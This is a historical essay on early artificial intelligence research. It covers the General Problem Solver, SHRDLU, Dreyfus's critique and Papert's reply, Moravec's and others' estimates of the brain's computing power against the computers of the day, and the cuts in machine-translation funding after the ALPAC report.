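### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was Newell, Shaw and Simon's most ambitious attempt to control the search. They presented it at a UNESCO conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper. GPS worked with "objects", such as logical formulas or chess positions, and "operators", which turn one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. To solve a problem, it had to find a series of operators that led from the starting object to the goal object.

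Its main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which the three explained with a domestic example. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and his car can change distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the shop doesn't know that he needs one, so he telephones. GPS followed the same kind of reasoning:

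1. It compared the present object with the goal and picked the most important difference.
2. It looked in a table for an operator that affects differences of that kind.
3. If the operator fitted the object, GPS applied it and started again with the result.
4. If the operator did not fit, GPS set itself the smaller problem of changing the object until it did.
5. If the smaller problem looked no easier than the one it was meant to help with, GPS gave it up and tried another operator.

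One of GPS's logic problems was to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". GPS started by swapping the two halves so that R came last, as in the goal. The left half still contained "if … then" where the goal had "or". The teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows that GPS first tried to apply a rule that did not fit, then dropped it because making it fit would be no easier than the current problem. It then used the rule that "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", which gave "P or Q, and R". Finally, it swapped P and Q.

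GPS could also plan. It ignored details such as the order of the symbols, solved the simplified problem, and used the steps of that solution as intermediate goals for the real one. Dividing a problem this way can reduce the number of sequences to search from 10 billion to 200,000.

The program was "general" in the sense that its heuristics were not specific to any subject. It solved logic problems and puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. But for each new subject, somebody had to specify the objects, the operators, the kinds of difference to look for and their order of importance. For logic, this meant twelve rules, six kinds of difference and a ranking of those differences. The programmers also supplied a table showing which rules affected which differences, although they thought a program could easily generate it.

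All this is easy to write down for logic, because people invented logic as a system of explicit rules. It is much harder to write down for the trip to nursery school. GPS could have followed the father's reasoning only if somebody had already given it the facts that cars need batteries, that repair shops sell them, that a shop's staff do not know what a customer needs until the customer asks, and that people can ask by telephone. The person who wrote that list would have done most of the work.

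Dreyfus found the same problem in the planning method. Before the program started, Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves sorted the twelve rules into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight, and no one had suggested how a machine could do it. Another program written to do the sorting would also need a way to identify the essential rules.

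In a 1962 paper on how to organise programs like GPS, Newell admitted that most of the problems he discussed were still at least partly unsolved. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the techniques had worked startlingly well on textbook logic but disappointed when Newell and Simon extended them to other situations. Means-ends analysis kept its reputation, and the citation for their 1975 Turing Award, printed with their lecture in Newell and Simon (1976), lists it among their contributions.

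### Microworlds and everyday knowledge

Researchers at MIT tried another approach, which was to invent worlds small enough to describe completely in a program. They called these "microworlds". The most famous microworld program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT as a doctoral student around 1970. It simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a person could type instructions and questions about them in ordinary English.

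When someone asked SHRDLU to pick up a big red block, it worked out the grammar of the sentence and searched its list of objects for one that was big, red and a block. If another block was on top, it first found somewhere to put that block. It could then answer questions about what it had done and why. If someone typed "the pyramid" and there were several, it used the earlier conversation to work out which one they meant, or asked them.

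These conversations looked like real understanding, and within the microworld they more or less were. But Winograd could give SHRDLU every fact that mattered because there were so few. The blocks had a size, a shape, a colour and a position, and SHRDLU didn't need to know anything about people losing them, buying them or being attached to them.

Other programs relied on similar restrictions. Daniel Bobrow, also at MIT, wrote one that solved algebra problems written in English, such as "Jane is three times as old as Mary was when …". It could do this because it treated every story as a description of an algebraic relationship. It needed no information about what a person was, or why anyone would want to know Jane's age.

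A program that handles ordinary language cannot make assumptions like these. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and given up hope of fully automatic, high-quality results, showed why with an example. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English speaker knows at once that the pen is a playpen, not a writing pen. Grammar and a dictionary are not enough to work this out, because the reader also needs to know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

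A programmer could add the sizes of pens, but understanding the next sentence would require some other fact, and no one could say in advance which. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Having the facts would not have been enough either, because a symbolic program that reasons by combining facts has more combinations to try with every fact it receives.

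Researchers realized this only gradually. The computer designer Danny Hillis, whom Muehlhauser quotes from McCorduck's history, arrived at MIT as a freshman in 1974 and found AI undergoing "explosive growth". By the time he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were looking harder. He recalled, "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

### Taube and Dreyfus

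Some people had objected much earlier. Haigh mentions in Communications of the ACM that a series of books attacked the promises of AI. One of the first was *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) by Mortimer Taube, an American librarian who ran a company that developed document retrieval methods. Taube complained that enthusiasts wrote about machines nobody had built as if they existed. He also argued that computers only manipulate symbols by formal rules, which cannot capture the meaning of ordinary language.

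Dreyfus went into more detail about actual programs, and Muehlhauser considers him the most substantive of the early critics. Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Newell, Shaw and Simon had done much of their work. RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart as a consultant to evaluate its AI research (Brey 2001). Dreyfus's 1965 report grew out of a talk he gave there in August 1964.

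He saw early success followed by trouble in game playing, problem solving and translation, while pattern recognition had lacked even the easy early success. In chess, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board in 1956. He wrote that nine years later the only improvement seemed to be that machines could play on a full-sized board, though badly. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves.

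Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common cause in that people do not solve such problems by searching, at least not at first. Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who said, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". The player could hardly have noticed this by checking every piece and all its possible defenders, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before making a move. Dreyfus concluded that the player had "zeroed in" on the piece because he was vaguely aware of the whole board, and only then started "counting out" the possible moves, which was the only one of the two steps that computers could do.

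He said people can also tell what is essential in a problem before they start solving it, and can understand an ambiguous phrase only as precisely as they need to. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow physicist at a bomb test. He argued that a digital computer, however, needs definite pieces of information. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine can't consider every such possibility because it would never finish, but if it ignores them it will sometimes miss the decisive fact.

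If this is right, early success in tasks that need only counting out tells us very little about the rest of intelligence. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. He was particularly scornful of the claim that a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary was an "important initial step" toward discovering how people understand language. He made the same criticism in the title of his report, which compares AI to alchemy. Alchemists had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold by similar methods.

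He suggested that people do the zeroing in and computers do the counting out. He thought that machines able to do both would have to be "of an entirely different sort" from digital computers. He later expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Dreyfus taught at MIT, and the AI researchers there were furious. The longest answer was Seymour Papert's draft memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Papert had already answered Dreyfus's claim that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 he arranged for Dreyfus to play against a new program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment.

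Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His sentence did describe those programs, but he had also written that digital computers were probably near the limit of what they could do. Greenblatt's program played decent tournament chess by searching likely moves, the method Dreyfus thought had stalled. Papert suspected that earlier programs had played so badly partly because they were full of bugs. They had played too few games for anyone to find the bugs.

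Papert's more general complaint was that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine a method as evidence that none existed. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a computer cannot work out the meaning of words from their context, because the context consists of other words whose meaning it also has to work out. Papert pointed out that the same reasoning would make it impossible to solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since each unknown depends on the other. He also objected that Dreyfus's horse race example compared real machines with superhuman people, since real people overlook allergies and quarrels too.

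Papert also thought that Dreyfus had no feeling for quantities. Dreyfus had written that in checkers, unlike chess, one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of choices per move in checkers at about seven. Looking twenty moves ahead would then mean checking seven to the power of twenty sequences, or about 80 million billion. At a million sequences a second, a computer would need some 2,500 years to choose one move. Dreyfus had accused AI researchers of underestimating the combinatorial explosion, but he had underestimated it too. He had also judged all possible digital computers by what Papert called the "puny machines" of their first decade.

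Papert denied that the field was stagnating. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of early papers published in 1963, so he found little recent progress. Early aviation pioneers built whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specific problems such as metals or control. An outsider who expected every engineer to produce a whole aeroplane might think that aviation was stagnating too.

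### Which of Dreyfus's points held?

Papert won many of the technical arguments, but his own theory of intelligence weakens the optimists' case. He thought that intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and ways of using it. A program that does just one thing well is therefore "more like an idiot savant than like an intelligent man", and nobody should expect one programmer with limited computer time to produce general intelligence. This is a good reason not to conclude either that AI is impossible because small programs failed or that it is close because they succeeded.

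Papert was also too quick to dismiss the problem of finding the right fact. When Dreyfus said that searching an enormous list would take too long, Papert answered that nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order. But a reader trying to understand "The box was in the pen" does not know what to look up. Papert admitted that researchers knew almost nothing about how quickly a computer could find the closest match to an item in a large list, a problem with "crucial implications" for retrieving information.

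Whether early success led to further progress depended on the task. Chess programs improved with decades of better programming and faster hardware, and one running on a phone can now beat a grandmaster. But researchers could not extend SHRDLU to ordinary conversation by adding more objects and rules, and success at chess did not carry over to other kinds of thinking. Dreyfus was right that early success was a poor guide to general intelligence, which the predictions were about.

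Dreyfus was also right that everyday knowledge and the ability to see what matters were central difficulties, and that GPS depended on people to structure its problems. He was wrong about chess, and wrong that the difficulties required a different kind of computer. In a later essay, he and his brother contrasted a school of AI that modelled intelligence on problem solving with one that modelled it on learning. The second school's neural networks now recognise faces and translate languages very well. As Dreyfus would have expected, they do not work through a list of features and rules written by a programmer, but they do run on digital computers. Dreyfus had accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he thought the calculations would take far too long.

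## How far short of the brain were the computers?

Dreyfus remarked that a digital computer would take far too long to simulate a brain. Published estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of a million, but even the lowest puts the brain about a million times ahead of the computers that AI researchers used in the 1970s. Most of the field's leaders thought this gap mattered little.

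### Turing and von Neumann

Alan Turing (1950) was more concerned about memory than speed. He wanted a machine to succeed at the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which it answers written questions and tries to pass for a person. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10 billion to a million billion bits. Turing favoured the lower figures and thought most of the capacity held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion bits to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man". By his figures, that is half the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already build a memory of 10 million bits.

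Turing thought existing machines were probably fast enough. Their components worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, which he called a "margin of safety". He thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. This comes to about a billion digits, the same as his estimate of the memory needed. He hoped to save most of the work by programming a simple, childlike mind and then teaching it.

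A computer whose components are a thousand times as fast as neurons still needs a thousandth as many of them to match the brain's total switching rate. The mathematician John von Neumann compared the numbers in lectures published in 1958, a year after he died. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) gives his figures as about 10 billion neurons in a brain and 10,000 active components in a computer. A neuron took 5 thousandths of a second to react, and a component took one millionth of a second. On these figures, the brain could make 2 trillion switches a second, 200 times as many as the computer's 10 billion.

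Even this overstates what the computer could do, because it carried out its instructions one after another and left most of its components idle at any moment. A brain works on many things at once, and von Neumann thought this was how it outperformed computers despite its slower parts. He also warned that the two arrangements are not freely interchangeable, because some steps of a calculation need the results of earlier steps.

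Von Neumann's estimate of memory was far higher than Turing's. He supposed that each neuron takes in about 14 bits a second and that people never truly forget anything, which gave 280 billion billion bits over sixty years. The psychologist Thomas Landauer later measured how much people actually remember, and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle describes the results in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. People retained nearly two bits a second, whether the material was pictures, words or music. That adds up to somewhat over a billion bits in a lifetime, which is close to Turing's guess. Landauer's figure probably leaves out much of what a brain has to store, such as how to see and how to walk, but von Neumann's assumption that we keep everything looks untenable.

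### Moravec's two calculations

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, a doctoral student of McCarthy's at Stanford, was trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions. He used a PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation machine that cost about half a million dollars and had become the standard computer for AI. It was far too slow even for this. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that lack of computing power was distorting the whole field. Researchers were looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist, like engineers trying to build an aeroplane with a feeble engine. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and he tried to calculate how much computing power AI would need.

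Moravec started with vision. The human optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels. Neurons near the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, perform simple operations on the picture, such as picking out edges. The part of the brain's surface that deals with vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. The eye can handle ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

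A PDP-10 with a carefully written program needed at least 10 seconds to perform one simple operation, subtracting the local average brightness, on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds. At 10,000 such operations per second, the human visual system was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast. Moravec divided this by ten because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, then rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

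His other calculation covered the whole brain. He wanted a measure that would work for any device, so he took one from information theory. If a device can go from its present state to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its computing power is (log₂ N) / t bits per second. A device with only one possible next state has zero computing power, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Moravec estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10. He assumed that a person has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change a thousand times a second. The number of possible next states is 2 to the power of 40 billion. Its base-2 logarithm is 40 billion, so a thousand changes a second gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 could choose among 2²⁷ combinations of instruction and storage location every microsecond, which gives 27 million bits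 a second. Many sequences of instructions differ only in their order and produce the same result, and when Moravec subtracted these he got 8.5 million. The brain's figure is therefore between 1.5 and 4.7 million times the PDP-10's.

Each researcher had much less computing power than this, because several people shared the machine and convenient programming languages wasted most of its speed. Moravec thought that one user running an interpreted program might get only 10,000 bits a second, which would make the brain's rate 4 billion times as high.

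### How good were the assumptions?

Moravec admitted that his assumptions about the brain were "not unassailable". The number of neurons is the least important of them. He assumed 40 billion, about half the modern count of about 86 billion. Von Neumann had used 10 billion in *The general and logical theory of automata* and in his later lectures. Moravec also assumed that the brain computes with its neurons and their connections rather than with some denser chemical code, which still seems right.

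Treating a neuron as a switch that changes every millisecond is much less safe. Merkle's *Brain limits* uses an average of about 10 impulses a second, which on its own would make Moravec's figure a hundred times too high. But each neuron receives signals through thousands of junctions called synapses, and each synapse may perform part of the computation. Merkle multiplies a million billion synapses by 10 impulses a second and gets 10¹⁶ operations a second, 250 times Moravec's figure.

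Moravec also assumed that the brain uses its neurons efficiently. Nervous tissue consumes a lot of energy, so natural selection should remove any that does nothing. This is a good argument that most neurons do something useful, but it doesn't show that a computer, with faster and more precise parts, would need as many steps to get the same result.

The comparison of bits also understated the computer's power, because Moravec counted every switch in the brain but only whole instructions in the PDP-10. He pointed out that a processor with 100,000 devices, each switching in a ten-millionth of a second, could in theory produce a trillion bits a second if someone rewired it for each task. The brain would then be only 40 times ahead. Nobody could do research by rewiring a computer for every experiment, so the larger gap was the one that mattered in practice, but most of it arose because the machine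 had to be able to run any program. Moravec later gave up this way of counting, and wrote in 1998 that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

The calculation from vision is sounder because it compares how long a brain and a computer take to do the same operation. It still assumes, without testing, that the deeper layers of the visual system compute as intensively as the retina, and Moravec guessed the factor of ten for skipping unnecessary work.

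*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) presented the two calculations as separate ways of reaching the same factor of a million. They agree less well than this suggests, because the vision figure reaches a million only before the reduction and covers only part of the brain. Still, the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for a PDP-10 to match a brain.

### McCarthy's reply

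McCarthy replied within about two weeks with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which opens by doubting the essay's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power of the time, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

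Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued from Moravec's own numbers. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, so a PDP-10 should be able to do everything the visual system does to a single picture in that time. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 model would need only about nine hours. McCarthy concluded that if Moravec knew how to make a computer see, he could demonstrate it on existing machines, though slowly.

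Neither he nor anyone else could, so more than speed was missing. But two days is how long a finished program would take on one picture, and someone inventing a program has to run it many times to find out what is wrong with it. Testing one version on a thousand pictures would have taken five years. Moravec had made this point in his essay, arguing for faster machines so that researchers could compare rival methods by experiment. McCarthy showed that speed was not enough for computer vision, but he did not answer Moravec's argument that researchers needed it to discover the right methods.

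Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) called McCarthy's view the "orthodoxy in AI at the time". The view dated from the beginning of the field, when McCarthy and colleagues named programming as the main obstacle in 1955. McCarthy still held it much later, when he wrote in *What is artificial intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers, that the computers of thirty years before were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

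This was a reasonable position at the time. A general-purpose computer can imitate any other machine if it has enough time and memory, so slowness seemed an inconvenience rather than a barrier. Computers also did arithmetic thousands of times faster than people, and the pioneers expected the right programs to give computers a similar advantage in other kinds of thinking. The failures researchers saw every day did not seem to come from slow hardware either. When search time grew exponentially with the size of a problem, even a much faster computer could handle only slightly larger problems, and running Bobrow's algebra program a million times faster would not have given it the concept of a person.

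In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of MIT contrasted a "Power strategy" of developing faster or more parallel computers and better general search methods with a "Knowledge strategy" of finding better ways to express and use particular facts. They favored the Knowledge strategy.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec wrote that the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program "barely budged from 1 MIPS" (million instructions per second). He thought AI had made little progress in those thirty years.

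AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS from the mid-1960s to the end of the 1980s because the researchers moved to cheaper and cheaper machines. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), they had access to $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, but the typical machine cost $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade. Budget cuts in the 1970s and the growing number of researchers who needed a machine were partly responsible. The shift was also partly a choice. In 1978 the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the standard PDP-10 and cost about 20 times as much. Even one of those would have been some 10,000 times too slow to match the brain, by Moravec's reckoning.

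Around 1990, computer prices had fallen so far that there were no cheaper machines to move to. The power available to an AI program then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read printed text reliably, take dictation and steer cars across the country. Chess also supports Moravec's case. Throughout the thirty years, computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving.

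Moravec also made a new estimate of the brain's computing power, based on the retina alone. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to do the retina's job. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina and concluded that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS.

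The figure for the retina is fairly reliable, but the step from the retina to the brain is not. Moravec described the human retina as less than a centimetre square, but an adult's covers about 11 square centimetres. The brain is therefore only a few thousand times as large, and his method should have given a few million MIPS. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who commented on the paper, compared numbers of neurons instead and found 1,000 to 10,000 times as many in the brain. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by these ratios gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which makes Moravec's estimate too high, not too low as Sandberg thought. Sandberg's stronger objection was that the retina is a flat, highly specialised tissue and may be a poor guide to the dense network of the cortex. His own rough count of signals passing between groups of cortical neurons came to 10 billion MIPS.

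Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and any other estimate of the brain would have fitted just as well with a different one. Phones also now play better than Deep Blue while using far less computing power, because their programs are better.

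### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, a sponsor could speed up progress enormously by dismissing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec should have shown that this computer also stayed at 1 MIPS, which he had not done.

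Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students they didn't need one. The special machines that some laboratories did get were disappointing. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

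He also worked out an example of dismissing researchers to buy faster computers, assuming that the cost of computing halved every year and that human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough computing power in year 20. If the sponsor kept only ten and gave each a supercomputer, they would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, since discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This doubt is sensible, but in raising it he concedes that progress did not depend on computing power alone.

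Hanson's other, more serious objection concerned the fields in which Moravec saw progress follow hardware, such as chess, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems they thought were hard because their programs knew too little, and a faster computer would not obviously help with that.

Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". Most of what people know is unconscious, and he thought a machine would need trillions of operations a second and a huge store of knowledge. Hanson asked whether hardware would make that knowledge easier to acquire. Moravec conceded only that other obstacles might become prominent if someone suddenly gave a few researchers vastly more computing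 power.

He had no good answer in 1998, but there is one now. Researchers give a system most of its knowledge by training a neural network on enormous quantities of text and pictures, which takes an enormous amount of computing. So they don't entirely have to choose between power and knowledge, because a program with enough power can extract the knowledge from examples. Hanson was still right that hardware alone was not enough, since people also had to invent the training methods and collect the data.

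### Moravec's own forecasts

Moravec also got his dates wrong, like the people he criticised. In 1976 he noted that the price of a given amount of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected cheap microprocessors to speed this up, with prices falling a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. At the time, a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in quantity, so a million dollars would buy a thousand. He expected the same money to buy the equivalent of a million in 1986, which he thought would put human equivalence "within reach".

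His later figures for the growth of computing imply about a 64-fold improvement over that decade, not the thousandfold he had expected. In 1990 supercomputers could do about a billion calculations a second, a thousandth of what he had expected a million dollars to buy in 1986. He had also planned to wire the million processors together, and his experience with the Connection Machine suggests that getting them to work together would have been hard.

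Meanwhile, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, from a trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion (100 million MIPS) in the late 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. By the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years, if AI received the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the 1980s he predicted a powerful enough $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 a $1,000 one in the 2020s. Grace (2015) found that by 2009 he thought it would take another 20 or 30 years.

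### Brain-sized computers

Most later estimates were higher than Moravec's. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated what emulating a brain would require, and Grace gives their figure for simulating every neuron's impulses as 10¹⁸ operations a second. Emulating a brain is more demanding than matching its abilities, since a program might achieve the same results another way. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy reviewed the main methods of estimation and favoured a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for doing the brain's tasks. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

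| Estimate | Method | Operations a second | Shortfall of a 1 MIPS computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Vision on a PDP-10, and switching neurons | 10¹² | 1 million times |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | 10 million times |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | 100 million times |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of cortical neurons | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion times |
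| *Brain limits* | Impulses arriving at synapses | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion times |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulating every neuron's impulses | 10¹⁸ | 1 trillion times |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Review of several methods | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10 million to 100 billion times |

By most of these estimates, computers have now caught up. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022 that sold for roughly $30,000, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, counting the low-precision multiplications and additions that neural networks use. This is ten times Moravec's last estimate and equal to the figure Carlsmith thought would probably suffice. Later chips are faster, and companies run hundreds of thousands of them. Also in 2022, Nvidia released a $1,600 graphics card for computer games that did nearly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so Moravec's 1998 forecast for cheap hardware was about right. Memory is further behind.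 Moravec thought a brain stored the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and one H100 has less than a thousandth of that.

But these are estimates of the computing needed to run a finished mind, and producing one can take far more. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. It uses each of them about once for every word or piece of a word it writes, in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 350 billion operations. A 1 MIPS computer with enough memory would have taken about four days per word. Training GPT-3, which means setting its parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or some 10 billion years on the same computer. By 2025, the research group Epoch AI was estimating that the largest training runs took more than a thousand times as many operations.

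A person's education may take an amount of computation comparable to training GPT-3. A brain that does 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 10²³ in its first thirty years, a third of what GPT-3's training took, and it also benefits from what evolution built in before birth. If a machine has to learn most of what it knows, the pioneers needed either a computer that matched the brain and ran for decades or a much faster one. Moravec saw part of this in 1998. He expected large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, to do the training once and copy the results into every robot.

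None of this strictly refutes McCarthy. GPT-3 was inefficient, since later researchers got the same abilities from much smaller models, and nobody knows how little computing human-level AI needs. But in fifty years nobody has found a program that would achieve it on a PDP-10, and the machine's memory makes it very unlikely that one exists. The PDP-10 had about 9.4 million bits, a hundredth of Turing and Landauer's lowest estimates. Disks could have held the rest, but reading from them was much slower.

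### Who argued from hardware at the time?

The shortfall now looks like one of the main reasons the predictions for the 1970s and 1980s failed, though this is mostly hindsight. Shannon had suggested that AI might need a new type of computer, and Good had worried about the number of neurons in the cortex, but the field's best-known critics, including Taube, Dreyfus and Lighthill, attacked it mainly on other grounds.

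Moravec did argue from hardware, but he was optimistic. He concluded that AI had failed so far because computers were too weak, that this would soon change, and that researchers should buy more powerful machines. He also wrote his essay three years after Lighthill's report, when several sponsors had already lost patience.

By his account, many early AI researchers openly suspected that their machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. He wrote in 1978 that they had since "swept under the rug" the idea that the machines might still be vastly inadequate. He attributed this partly to wishful thinking, partly to a feeling that nothing could be done, and partly to a fear that raising the possibility would make AI look impractical and lead to a loss of funding.

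## Who withdrew funding in the 1970s, and for what reasons?

AI researchers had good reason for this fear by 1978, when Moravec described it. The American government had largely stopped paying for machine translation after 1966. Britain's Science Research Council had lost confidence in much of AI in 1973, and ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, had begun to ask what military use its AI projects had. The sponsors' reasons differed from case to case and went beyond the field's broken promises, which people often give as the whole explanation.

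### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who didn't know the language punched Russian sentences onto cards, and the machine printed lines such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist in charge, predicted that machines might be translating texts in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence".

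The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. A rule could make it swap two words, add or drop a word, or choose between two translations by checking a code attached to a neighbouring word. The researchers had selected the sentences, many about chemistry, so that these rules would be enough.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who in 1951 became the first person to work on machine translation full time, had given up on Dostert's goal by 1960. The sponsors had treated translation as a practical job that computers could do long before they could think. But if Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, as he argued with his example of the box in the pen, then translating as well as an average human translator required a good part of human-level AI. He advised researchers to give up either full automation or high quality.

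The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which paid for most of the work, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories executive who had disagreed with McCarthy about AI in 1961.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reprints four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. Russian has one word for onions and bows, and two of the systems printed "onion/bow" in a list of seeds. The US Air Force's system translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and another system, based on Georgetown's work, translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". A person who knew the article was about biology would not have made these mistakes. The committee said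 the sentences from 1954 were more readable than any of these translations, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

Most of the machine translations were understandable but hard to read. In one test, people who read physics papers in the Air Force system's raw output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after an editor had corrected the output, readers were 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower. Editing also eliminated the savings from using a machine. In ALPAC's own trial, it took as long as translating from scratch, and the Air Force's edited translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for human translators on contract. The Air Force's edited translations took 109 days on average, while the Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used freelance translators,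 guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

The committee also found that the government didn't need more translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract but gave work to only about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved much. It had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related research, and ALPAC was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend more on mechanising a small and "already economically depressed industry".

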